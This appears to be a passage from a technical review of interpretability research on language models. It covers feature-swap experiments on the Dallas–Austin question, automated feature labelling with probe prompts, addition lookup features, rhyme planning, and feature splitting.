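Lindsey and colleagues repeated the swap with features from other prompts. The features that stood for places other than U.S. states required a stronger injection to change the answer. The researchers suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism that this prompt uses. If so, the second step works more readily when "Texas" is replaced with another state, such as "California", than when it is replaced with a country.

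It is still unclear how common this kind of structure is. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. The Dallas prompt is a clear case they selected from a larger, less clear set.

### The same swap in Gemma

Hanna and colleagues reproduced the central result with their library. They made graphs of the Dallas and Oakland prompts for Gemma-2-2B, using cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million features, and labeled the features by hand. They found features for Texas in the Dallas graph and for California in the Oakland graph.

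For the swap, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features at the word "Dallas" by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. They constrained the intervention to layers 16 to 21, which is late enough for all the features concerned to have an effect. The five most likely next tokens changed as follows:

| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
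| Austin | 44.1% | Sacramento | 30.3% |
| not | 7.7% | San | 11.2% |
| the | 5.3% | Austin | 8.7% |
| Texas | 4.1% | not | 7.7% |
| Fort | 3.6% | the | 4.1% |

(The figure with these numbers words the prompt as "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The question is the same.)

"Sacramento" was not among the five most likely tokens before the swap and was by far the most likely one afterwards. "Austin" kept almost 9%, which suggests that the swap was incomplete. This could be due to a shortcut like the one in Haiku, or to Texas features that the researchers did not include. "San" begins the names of several large Californian cities that are not the capital. Its rise may mean that the injected features also promote Californian places directly, without "say a capital" narrowing them down. "Texas" and "Fort" (presumably the start of "Fort Worth") had a similar position before the swap.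 A middle feature can thus have some direct effect on the output even if most of its influence goes through other features.

The result is evidence that a second model, from a different company and with a different set of transcoders, also represents the state as an intermediate step. The experiment does not repeat the other half of the Haiku experiments, which suppressed "capital" and "say a capital", so the evidence that the two branches are separate comes only from Haiku.

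### Sorting features with probe prompts

In all these graphs, people decided which features to call "Texas" and which to call "say Austin". This takes an experienced researcher about two hours per prompt, and two researchers may disagree. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, replaced most of these decisions with fixed rules and tested them on Gemma-2-2B, again with cross-layer transcoders.

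The procedure starts from a finished attribution graph and keeps only the features with the most influence on the answer. A language model then lists the concepts in the prompt, such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and writes five to ten short probe prompts about them. The probes keep the sentence structure and vary the content. Birardi runs each probe through Gemma and records the token where each feature is most active, called its peak.

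The rules depend on whether a peak falls on a content word, such as "Dallas", or on one of about 87 function words, such as "is", "the" and "of". They also use a measure of sparsity, (peak − mean) / peak, which is low when a feature is about equally active on many tokens.

| Group | Rule | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic, single word | Peaks on the same token in at least 80% of probes, with no more than one distinct peak token | "Dallas" |
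| Semantic, concept | Peaks on several related content words; layer 3 or earlier, or a semantic confidence of at least 0.50 | "Texas" |
| Relationship | Median sparsity below 0.45 | "(capital) related" |
| Say-X | Peaks on function words in at least 50% of probes; consistency on function words of at least 0.90; layer 7 or later | "Say (Austin)" |

The procedure also leaves out any feature that meets its group's conditions on fewer than 60% of the probes. If a feature qualifies for more than one group, the procedure uses a weighted score to choose between them, with 40% of the weight on how consistent the peaks are and 20% on the layer. It names a Say-X feature after the nearest content word in a set direction from the function word. For "is", that direction is forward, so a feature that peaks on "is" in "The capital is Austin" is named "Say (Austin)".

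The Say-X rule classifies a feature by where it activates and which layer it is in, without using its decoder vector or its effect on any token's score. This is a reasonable shortcut for prompts that end in "is", because the features that promote the answer have to be active there. It would not work for the acronym, because the strongest examples for "say DAG" show the feature active on name fragments such as the "Mes" of "Mesdag". These are not function words, so the rule would probably reject one of the clearest output features in the literature. It would also accept a layer 10 feature that only detected the word "is".

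The naming rule works poorly for categories because it always produces a single word. Birardi's example of a Say-X feature is a layer 20 feature named "Say (capital)". It is active on "is" and "the" in many contexts and is most active just before the word "capital". This suggests that it promotes the word "capital", whereas "say a capital" in the Haiku graph promotes names like Austin. The two features may therefore behave quite differently despite their nearly identical labels.

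There is no group for middle features either. Birardi's results use three names for Texas features: "Texas", "(Texas) related" and "Say (Texas)". Some of these features may well do different things. But the rules can only describe a feature's role by where it peaks, whereas the Texas features in the Haiku graph were defined by leading from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

### Which features carry over to Oakland

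Birardi also compared the Dallas and Oakland prompts, without changing anything inside the model, to see which of the features that matter for Dallas also matter in the same way for Oakland. A feature counts as transferred if its activation patterns in the two cases have a cosine similarity above 0.80.

| | Transferred | Failed to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Features (of 39) | 25 (64%) | 14 (36%) |
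| Mean layer | 6.3 | 16.4 |
| Standard deviation | 5.2 | 5.8 |

The paper's abstract gives 64% as the transfer rate of early-layer features and 16.4 as the mean layer of Say-X features. Both descriptions are close but not exact. According to the detailed results, 64% of all 39 features transferred, and 16.4 is the mean layer of the 14 that did not. Those 14 are mostly Say-X features such as "Say (Austin)", concentrated in layers 14 to 18.

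Birardi concludes that early layers build structure that the model can reuse for any state, and that late layers specialise in particular output tokens. The ten-layer gap is large for a 26-layer model, but the method accounts for part of it, because no feature before layer 7 can count as Say-X.

The choice of prompts also explains much of the pattern. The two questions share every word except the name of the city. Features for "capital", "containing" and "is" have the same words to respond to in both, so one would expect them to transfer, and "Say (Austin)" has no business in a question about California. The informative cases are those where a feature's kind and the content of the question point in different directions, and the breakdown by group contains some:

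- "Dallas" and "Texas" do not appear in the Oakland graph, although they are not Say-X features.
- "Say (capital)" appears in both graphs with nearly the same value, 0.053 for Dallas and 0.055 for Oakland, although it is a Say-X feature.

Whether a feature transfers seems to depend more on whether it is specific to one state than on whether it is an input or output feature. "Say (capital)" is useful for both questions, but "Dallas" is useful for only one.

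The evidence is also narrow. The study covers five short factual prompts, including the Dallas and Oakland questions, and the transfer result comes from that pair alone. Birardi tuned the thresholds on circuits also used in the evaluation and had no separate test set. The method produced no valid groups on a French prompt with English probes.

The most important gap is that Birardi made no interventions. A label like "Say (Austin)" describes a feature's effect on the output, but the only evidence for it in the study is the feature's activations. Activations are a poor substitute, since Birardi found a correlation of 0.02 between how active a feature was and how much it influenced the answer in the graph. A direct test would be to suppress the "Say (Austin)" group and measure the probability of "Austin". Birardi lists such ablations as future work.

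## Adding 36 and 59: features that need two descriptions

The labels in the acronym and Dallas graphs rest on samples of text. Nobody can list everything that activates a "Texas" feature, so a researcher who names it has to guess how far the pattern extends. Sums of small numbers don't have this problem. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all of them, with prompts such as "calc: 36+59=". (The prefix "calc:" is there for their 18-layer model, which gets 98.6% of these sums right. Haiku gets them all right and does not need it.)

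One feature responds to certain final digits in the question and promotes a different final digit in the answer. Its input-side and output-side descriptions are both precise, and neither can replace the other.

### Plotting a feature over every sum

The researchers drew an operand plot for each feature active at the "=", where the model produces its answer. This is a 100 × 100 grid with the first number on one axis, the second on the other, and the feature's activation in each cell. For these prompts, the plot is a complete record of when the feature is active.

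An output weight plot shows how strongly the feature directly raises or lowers the score of each number from 0 to 99. The researchers also checked numbers up to 999, because a feature that promotes 95 may also promote 195, 295 and every other number ending in 95. This plot is less complete than the operand plot because it leaves out the feature's indirect effects through later features.

A third plot, for features active at the two numbers, shows which number tokens would directly activate a feature, much like the de-embeddings of Dunefsky and colleagues.

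Most of the important features at the "=" belong to three types, which differ in the shape of their operand plots. In the labels, an underscore means that any digits can come before the final one, and "~" means "approximately".

| Type | Shape in the operand plot | Example | When the example is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add function | Horizontal or vertical stripes | "add _9" | A number ending in 9 is one of the two |
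| Lookup table | A grid of points | "_6 + _9" | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Sum | Diagonal lines | "sum = _5" | The sum ends in 5 |

Some other features are active on almost every sum, and others have irregular plots that look like mixtures of these types. The irregular ones have less influence on the answer. Features also differ in precision. Some depend on an exact final digit, while others respond to a range of numbers up to 50 wide.

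The graph for 36 + 59 has two main branches, although the paper divides the second one further by precision:

- "add _9" → "_6 + _9" → "sum = _5", which finds the final digit
- "add ~57" → "~36 + ~60" → "sum ~92", which finds the approximate size

Features for the two numbers, such as "_6" and "~59", feed into both branches. The branches then combine in "sum = _95", which promotes the answer. Neither branch is enough to identify the answer alone, but together they leave little doubt, because 95 is only 3 away from 92, while 85, the next closest number ending in 5, is 7 away.

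The "_6 + _9" feature converts the question's final digits into the final digit of the answer. If the features match their labels exactly, "_6 + _9" is active on 200 of the 10,000 sums, while "sum = _5" is active on 1,000, because five pairs of final digits give a sum ending in 5 (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8) and each pair accounts for 200 sums. But both features favour answers ending in 5, so they could look alike in an output weight plot.

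### Why one feature cannot recognise a sum

The model has a feature for each pair of digits because, as Ameisen and colleagues show, it can't get a feature for all sums ending in 5 in one step.

Suppose that a feature at the "=" takes its input directly from the two numbers, a and b. Attention brings in one contribution from each, and the encoder adds them up:

h(a, b) = f(a) + g(b) + c

Here h is the pre-activation and c is a constant. The functions f and g can have any shape, so f could be high for numbers ending in 6 and low for all others. The pre-activation is affine in the two operands in the sense that no term depends on both of them.

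Now suppose the feature is active on both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Adding the two pre-activations gives

h(6, 9) + h(7, 8) = f(6) + g(9) + f(7) + g(8) + 2c = h(6, 8) + h(7, 9)

If both pre-activations on the left are above the feature's threshold, their total is more than twice the threshold. The total on the right is the same, so at least one pre-activation there must also be above the threshold. The feature is therefore active on 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, which end in 4 and 6. The paper calls this the parallelogram constraint. The four sums are the corners of a parallelogram (here a square) in the operand plot, and a feature that is active at two opposite corners must be active at a third.

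The same argument applies to any sum that several pairs produce. A feature that takes input directly from the numbers can't be active on exactly those pairs, but it can be active for only a single pair of final digits. Let f be 1 for numbers ending in 6, let g be 1 for numbers ending in 9, let both be 0 otherwise, and let c be −1.5. Then h is positive only when both conditions hold, just as the toy feature in the Texas example needed both "Texas" and "capital". The lookup features are an intermediate step of this kind, and a later feature can take input from five of them and become active when any one of them is.

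Lindsey and colleagues describe the feature as responding to a 6 and a 9 in either order, which adds a complication. By the same argument, a feature that read the numbers directly and was active on both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 would also have to be active on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. The "add" features may help a lookup feature avoid this, since some of them are active when either number meets a condition, and a lookup feature takes input from them as well as from the numbers. Attention can also differ between sums, and then the simple formula no longer holds.

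As in the Texas example, a sparse autoencoder could represent the digits of the question and the answer separately, without a feature for the rule that connects them. In the transcoder, the "_6 + _9" feature represents one entry in the addition table. Its input side responds to the question and its output side contributes to the answer, so describing it only as an input feature or only as an output feature would leave out half of the entry.

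### Suppressing digits

To check the graph, the researchers reversed groups of features in Haiku. (The text describes setting each feature to the negative of its original value, while the figure gives a factor of −2.)

| Suppressed features | Answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| "_6" | 98 |
| "_9" | 91 |
| "_6 + _9" | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| "sum = _95" | Spread over a wider range |

Suppressing "_6" or "_9" also suppressed the rest of the final-digit branch, including "_6 + _9" and "sum = _5", but left "sum ~92" mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the two numbers suppressed "sum ~92" but left the final-digit branch mostly intact, so the two branches are largely separate. After suppressing "_6 + _9", the answer stayed near the right value but its final digit was no longer correct, as expected if only the size branch remained.

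The changes in the answer show that the features affect its final digit, but they don't show what calculation the model performs once a digit is missing. Without the 6, the model might answer 98 because it adds 9 to itself, gets 18, and keeps the 8. But by the same reasoning it should answer 92 when "_9" is suppressed, because 6 + 6 = 12, and it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such numerology "must be taken with a grain of salt".

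Interventions are also necessary because a feature with a regular operand plot may have no effect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines addition in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. It identifies 87 addition features in LlamaScope, a public collection of dictionaries for that model. Most of these features closely match single neurons, but 24 do not. Only 10 of the 24 are active on the addition prompts, and those 10 have some periodic structure. Suppressing the 24 had no noticeable effect on the model's accuracy, so the paper regards them as artefacts of incomplete training.

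That conclusion may be too strong. Suppressing the other 63 features lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, while suppressing all 87 lowered it to 30.6%. If both tests used the same suppression strength, the 24 features must matter in combination with the others, even though they do little alone.

### A label taken from the next number

The "_6 + _9" feature is also active in ordinary text, often where no sum is visible. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations. One observation starts at minute 6, the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicts an end at minute 45. The feature is also active in a table of rising costs and in academic citations such as "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995".

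The citation involves the same sum as the original prompt. It gives the volume number as 36, and the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. The 59 isn't in the text, so the model has to get it from learned information about the journal. The graph contains features for journals founded around 1960, features for journals founded in years ending in 0, and five features that also appear in the simple sums.

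When the researchers replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9" on this prompt, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence for what a lookup feature writes than the 98 in the previous experiment, because here they inserted a feature whose label implies a sum ending in 8. Suppressing "_6 + _9" had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its indirect effect through the sum features was strong enough to change the prediction. A plot of direct weights would therefore understate what the feature does.

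Before they had operand plots, Ameisen and colleagues labeled features like this one from text examples. They mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for "sum = _5" because the next number in the examples ended in 5. This mistake is easy to make because the next number appears in the text, while one of the numbers being added may not. The operand plot corrects it by including sums such as 7 + 8, where a "sum = _5" feature would be active and a "_6 + _9" feature would not.

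"A number ending in 5" correctly described what the feature promotes. The mistake was to infer from this that the feature is active on every sum ending in 5. Automatic labels based on the tokens that follow an activation can lead to the same mistake.

What a feature writes can also be hard to see from the next token. Lindsey and colleagues studied the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes with "27". The "4 + 5" features push the model towards "9", as they would if the prompt ended there. They also activate later features that use the 9 as an intermediate result. Other features, which recognise the type of expression, help the model favour this second route. The "4 + 5" features read and write the same things whether or not the prompt continues, but the rest of the prompt affects how the model uses their output.

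Ameisen and colleagues made other mistakes with addition features. They had trouble distinguishing approximate features of different widths, and they couldn't always tell whether a feature responded only to a few numbers or whether those numbers were common in their data. They expect such mistakes to be much worse for topics such as refusal, where dozens of features may differ only slightly. A label like "harmful request" may cover features at different depths that have different functions.

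In the Dallas graph, several "say Austin" features might all come before the word "Austin", yet one could depend on Texas and capitals while another depended on Austin's music scene. A better test could use a partial operand plot, built from questions about the capital, largest city and music scene of each of the 50 states. This would separate those two features, but it would cover only the questions it included, and the features might still differ on other text.

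### From one sum to the whole addition table

On the prompt 36 + 59, "_6 + _9" and "sum = _5" are both active and both favour a final 5. The graph of this prompt can't show that "sum = _5" is the more general feature, because the other four digit pairs that could activate it are absent. Virtual weights can show this because they don't depend on the prompt. For a cross-layer transcoder, they include everything the earlier feature writes to the layers in between.

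Ameisen and colleagues calculated virtual weights between all features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the connections made sense:

- The lookup features for 6 + 9, for 7 + 8 and for other pairs with the same final digit all feed into features that promote answers ending in 5.
- "_6 + _9" also feeds into features for sums ending in 15, 25 and so on, which probably need input about the sum's size as well.
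- "add _9" feeds into "_9 + _9", "_0 + _9" and other lookup features that involve a 9.
- "~36 + ~60" receives input from "add ~62" as well as from the "add ~57" feature in the original graph.

In the first of these, several features that each read one pair of digits feed into a feature that represents their shared result, as the parallelogram constraint requires.

Outside arithmetic, virtual weights are much harder to interpret. Features far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so almost any two have some weight between them. Researchers call a weight interference when it does nothing useful. For example, the largest weights for the "say a game name" feature, discussed in the acronym case, led to features for peptides, car design and calendar dates.

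Restricting the features to a small domain, as with the sums, removes much of the interference. Another method is to take account of how often two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use two versions, where V is the virtual weight:

ERA = V × average of (source activation, counted as zero where the target is inactive)

TWERA = V × average of (source activation × target activation) / average of (target activation)

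ERA stands for "expected residual attribution", and TWERA stands for "target-weighted expected residual attribution". TWERA gives more weight to text where the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have unrelated causes.

In a made-up example, "say a game name" is active on two tokens with strengths 1 and 3. A "board games" feature is active on the same tokens with strengths 2 and 4, and has a virtual weight of 0.2. Its TWERA is 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 3) / (1 + 3) = 0.7. A "peptides" feature has a larger virtual weight of 0.9 but is inactive on both tokens, so its TWERA is 0.

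With this correction, the real feature's strongest connections included features for billiards, blackjack and sudoku, but also features for common words such as "of" and "in". A tiny virtual weight can get a high TWERA if the two features are often active together. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so their connection gets a value of zero even though it matters.

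Counting how often features are active together can suggest that a weight is interference, but it can't show that the weight is harmful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) tests for harm directly in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The token "IN" has its largest direct output weight to "utions", as if to complete a word. In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so any effect this weight has on the prediction makes the prediction worse.

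The same study found that large weights are sometimes useful and sometimes not. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error). But close to half of a random sample of weights helped on average, so removing interference would still leave tens of millions of weights to interpret in a very small model.

Interference also affects "say X" labels, because each entry in a feature's list of promoted tokens is in effect a virtual weight to an output token. The odd tokens on the "say 15" feature's list probably come from interference. An operand plot avoids this problem because it shows what activates the feature when the model runs. Changing the feature and measuring the model's output provides comparable evidence for the output side.

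## A planned rhyme: features for a word that is said later

In the acronym, the Dallas question and the sum, the answer is the next token, so a feature that affects the answer also affects the next token. In a rhyming couplet, a feature that affects the rhyming word need not affect the next token. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense at the end of the line.

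Important parts of the graph were at the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing the line word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end, where rhyme features and meaning features would together promote "rabbit".

### From the newline to the last word

In simplified form, the main path is:

- "it" → "rhymes with eet/it/et" → "rabbit" and "habit" → "say rabbit" → the output token

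The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active at the newline. The "say rabbit" features are active at the last token before the rhyme, and attention carries the information across the words in between. (The full graph also has features for earlier sounds in the word, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".)

"Say rabbit" is an output feature, like "say Austin". The "rabbit" features are more like "Texas", since they represent something that is not in the prompt and act through a later feature. Unlike "Texas", which is only a step towards the answer, they represent the word that the model will output several words later.

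Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing features at the newline. Suppressing the features for the planned words or the rhyme, or injecting others, strongly affected the probability of the last word. They then reversed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature, which had played the same planning role in another poem. They made this change at one token at a time, and it affected the last word only when made at the newline.

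This is not surprising for "rabbit" and "habit", because those features are active only at the newline, so there is nothing to suppress elsewhere. The result for "green" is more informative, because activating that feature just before the model chose the rhyming last word did not make the model say "green". At least at that strength, the feature does not behave like a "say green" feature.

The planned word also affects the words before it. In the graph for "like" in the second line, the same "rabbit" features promote a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model produced a transition that suited "habit" instead. When they had the model rewrite the whole line, with 500 samples per experiment, it restructured the line to reach the new ending.

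In a random sample of 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" gave a line about the path of "a lone white rabbit". One listed success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which may mean that the feature represents the animal more than the exact word, though one line is weak evidence.

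Injection shows what the model does with an inserted plan, but not how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the cross-layer transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. It is impossible to tell which from the rhymes alone. *What's the plan?* (2026) points out that earlier poetry generators did well with relatively simple tools, so rhyming may need little planning.

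### Representing, intending and saying a word

The "green" feature is active on the word "green", including misspellings of it, in many contexts. These examples make it look as clearly like an input feature as the "digital" feature. But at the newline, it determines how the next line ends.

The feature's direct logit effect would not reveal its role in producing "green", because attention carries that effect to a later position. Direct logit effect concerns only the token right after the feature's position, which here is "His" or whatever word opens the line. The feature can therefore contribute to a later "green" even if the word is missing from its list of promoted tokens, and finding "green" at the top of that list would not mean that the feature makes the model output the word immediately. Any score measured on the next token has the same gap.

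A feature can therefore be related to a word in at least three ways, and each needs different evidence:

| Relation | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the word | The feature is active where the text contains or implies the word | "green" on the word "green" |
| The model intends to say it later | Changing the feature changes a later word, and the words that prepare for it | "rabbit" at the newline |
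| The model is about to say it | Changing the feature changes the next token | "say rabbit" at the last token before the rhyme |

("Intends" describes a causal role and implies nothing about a mind.) A feature has these roles at a particular position, so the same feature can have different roles in different texts. In a sentence about grass, the "green" feature only represents a word, but at the end of a line of verse it can be part of a plan.

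Evidence that activations predict a later word is often mistaken for evidence that they cause it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) had several open models continue a children's story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. They trained a probe (a small classifier) to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. They then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Each model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

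The probe could predict the animal from information that the model hardly used. But the swap didn't change earlier tokens, so a plan spread over several positions could have remained.

### A definition of planning

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by its effects. A model plans a word if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to say the word at some point after the next token.
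- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce text beforehand that makes the word fit.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as early as the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin". This would be forward planning only, because a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital. The "rabbit" features meet both conditions because they also affect the earlier word "like".

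Hanna and Ameisen studied five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, to see how planning depends on model size. They used the transcoders Hanna and colleagues had released with their library. Each transcoder covers a single layer and has 163,840 features.

The main tasks need a plan just one word ahead. In each, the model has to choose a small word that agrees with a content word it has not yet said:

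- "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because "accountant" comes next.
- "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is", because the answer is 1.
- A Spanish description of a sea animal with eight tentacles should continue with "el", because "pulpo" (octopus) is masculine.

All the models did well on the more common words "a" and "are". The less common ones show the effect of size:

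| Model size | "an" when it is correct | "is" when it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never; the models always say "a" | Fail |
| 4B | Between the small and large models | Just below chance |
| 8B | Better than 4B | Always correct |
| 14B | Correct in over 80% of cases | Always correct |

In Spanish, the models improved with size on the feminine "la" but never got more than 60% right. They also had few planning features on these prompts, and those few responded to the English word, which has no gender.

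The small models can do the arithmetic. When the researchers supplied the verb, even the smallest model gave the right number, and it usually did so even when the verb was wrong, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". When it had to choose the verb itself, it did not use the number in time.

### Separating "accountant" from "say an"

In the 14B model's graph for the first prompt, features for "accountant" are active at "is". They feed into features that promote the beginning of the word, such as "say acc", and these feed into features that promote "a" or "an". As in Haiku, the planning features seem to represent the word and are not specific to planning.

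Even an output label can be unclear about when the model will output the token. The "say acc" features promote "acc", but the next token is "an", so the model outputs "acc" one step later than the label suggests.

To find planning features automatically, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that were active at the last token of the prompt and met an output-side or input-side condition. Either the feature promoted the planned word or its beginning (output side), or the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most (input side). Both "accountant" and "say acc" therefore count as parts of one plan.

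Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. The same changes had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", probably because the model can say "a" without a plan and still be right most of the time. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

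These results don't show whether the "accountant" features promote "an" themselves. Their decoder vectors might happen to point towards "an" in the unembedding, which would make a separate next-token feature unnecessary. The researchers tested this by changing the planning features again while freezing all the others, so that only direct effects remained.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each unit of "accountant" adds 0.1 to the score of "an" directly and 0.5 to the activation of "say an", and that each unit of "say an" adds 2 to the score. Raising "accountant" from 2 to 10 then adds 0.8 to the score directly and 8 through "say an". Freezing "say an" leaves only the 0.8.

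In the real models, freezing made the effects much weaker, and multiplying the planning features then did harm as often as it helped. The planned word therefore affects the article mostly through other features. Steering on unrelated stories is consistent with this, since the planning features often made the models output the planned word, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. The link to the article seems to depend on a context that needs an article.

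One could object that the models treat "an accountant" as a single unit, so saying "an" is just the start of saying the word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this explanation is much less plausible for "is 1", where the models show the same pattern.

The separation is less clean in Chinese, which places a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The correct measure word depends on the noun. In ten test sentences, the researchers replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another. This produced the expected measure word in 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. Direct effects alone were about half as large. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a "bird" feature may promote the measure word for birds with help only from a general "say a measure word" feature, which would make the planned-word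 feature partly a next-token feature too.

### Couplets without a planned word

Planning a whole line ahead is harder, and the Qwen-3 models rarely do it. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines of couplets, and the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, its graphs usually contain features for a sound, such as the "-ayed" in "stayed", rather than features for a planned word like "rabbit". Near the end of the second line, attention brings forward information about this sound, and the model picks a word that has it.

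The sound features affect the rhyme. Suppressing them and injecting the sound features from another couplet made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is forward planning in a loose sense, because the features specify a sound rather than a particular word.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from two lines, one that a model had written while they steered it and one that it had written on its own. When they steered the model towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about equally often after both lines. The earlier steering had changed the line, but the changes did not make the new rhyme more likely.

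A few graphs for the larger models have features for a specific word, such as a "say night" feature that is active before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the models on unrelated stories and looked for coherent text that contained the word and led up to it. Even the 14B model produced such text in only about 10% of cases. Haiku differs from these models in training and transcoder as well as size, so the comparison does not show that size alone explains the gap.

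In the couplets, "end of line" features also have two roles at different times. They are most active just before a newline, so "say newline" would be a reasonable label. Raising them early in the second line made the models end it early, as that label predicts. But suppressing them at the end of the first line made most models fail to rhyme, with accuracy falling below 20% on couplets that they had all rhymed before. Hanna and Ameisen's explanation is that these features also mark the place where attention must later look for the rhyme.

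In that second role, the features neither identify a word nor promote one. An attribution graph with frozen attention has no edge for this role, so the researchers could find it only through interventions.

### Words that a model could say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence without using transcoders. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to find directions in the residual stream that make a model likely to say a given token, now or later. It mostly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later and larger model than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

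Unlike a direct logit effect, the Jacobian lens allows for the remaining layers, by first applying a matrix that estimates what they do to a vector:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, h_final is the stream after the last layer, and W_U is the unembedding. The average covers 1,000 prompts and every position t′ from t onwards. Averaging over later positions matters for planning because the lens then includes effects on later tokens that a direct logit effect leaves out.

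When the first line was "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". Replacing the "fight" direction with the "light" direction changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the representation meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

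A word can also be available to the model without the model planning to use it in the current text. In one experiment, researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" in the middle layers and the rest of "crookedly" in the last few. In another experiment, the researchers injected a direction for "lightning" into the user's message. The model reported lightning when it named the thought that someone might have implanted, but did not say the word earlier in its reply.

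Because the lens averages over present and later tokens, its list of words does not show when the model will output them. The paper separates the middle layers, which hold words the model could output now or later, from the last layers, which hold the next token, but it states that there is no principled definition of the difference. Next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers too.

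The paper also applied the lens to sparse autoencoder features and found that only a small fraction have decoder vectors that align with these directions. Many of the others track syntax or similar bookkeeping. So for most autoencoder features, a word that the model might say, now or later, poorly describes what the feature writes.

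## "During" and "Aunt Sally": what a "say X" label leaves unexplained

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A label such as "say rabbit" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that the model has one feature for producing a word, whatever the context. Features also seemed to become less general as the cross-layer transcoder became larger.

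### One word, many features

When a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features, researchers call it feature splitting. The training loss can reward this, as an invented example shows. Suppose an MLP layer helps to produce "during" in both "shortages during the war" and "bleeding during the operation". In both cases it adds one unit of a "during" direction. It also adds 0.3 units of a history direction in the text about the war, and 0.3 units of a medicine direction in the text about the operation. Three dictionaries could approximate this output:

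| Dictionary | Features in total | Active on each prompt | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general "say during" feature | 1 | 1 | 0.045 |
| A general feature plus one for each context | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A separate "say during" feature for each context | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The general feature's best output is (1, 0.15, 0.15), which is wrong by 0.15 in two directions. The separate features write (1, 0.3, 0) and (1, 0, 0.3), so they make no error, and only one is active at a time. They have the lowest loss but take up more of the dictionary than a single general feature. A larger dictionary will therefore tend to split features more, which fits what Ameisen and colleagues found.

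Both separate features promote "during" more than any other token, so their lists of promoted tokens would look much the same, but they activate on different text. A fuller label for one of them would be "say 'during' in text about wars", which describes both its input and its output, as the label for "_6 + _9" had to.

The parallelogram constraint explains why the addition features had to be separate. The division of "during" may come from the dictionary instead, since the features became narrower while Haiku stayed the same. This evidence is not conclusive, because a small dictionary can also merge things that are separate in the model. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several organisations, describes a similar uncertainty. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and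 "-es", as well as one for "-ent". The researchers could not tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split a single rule.

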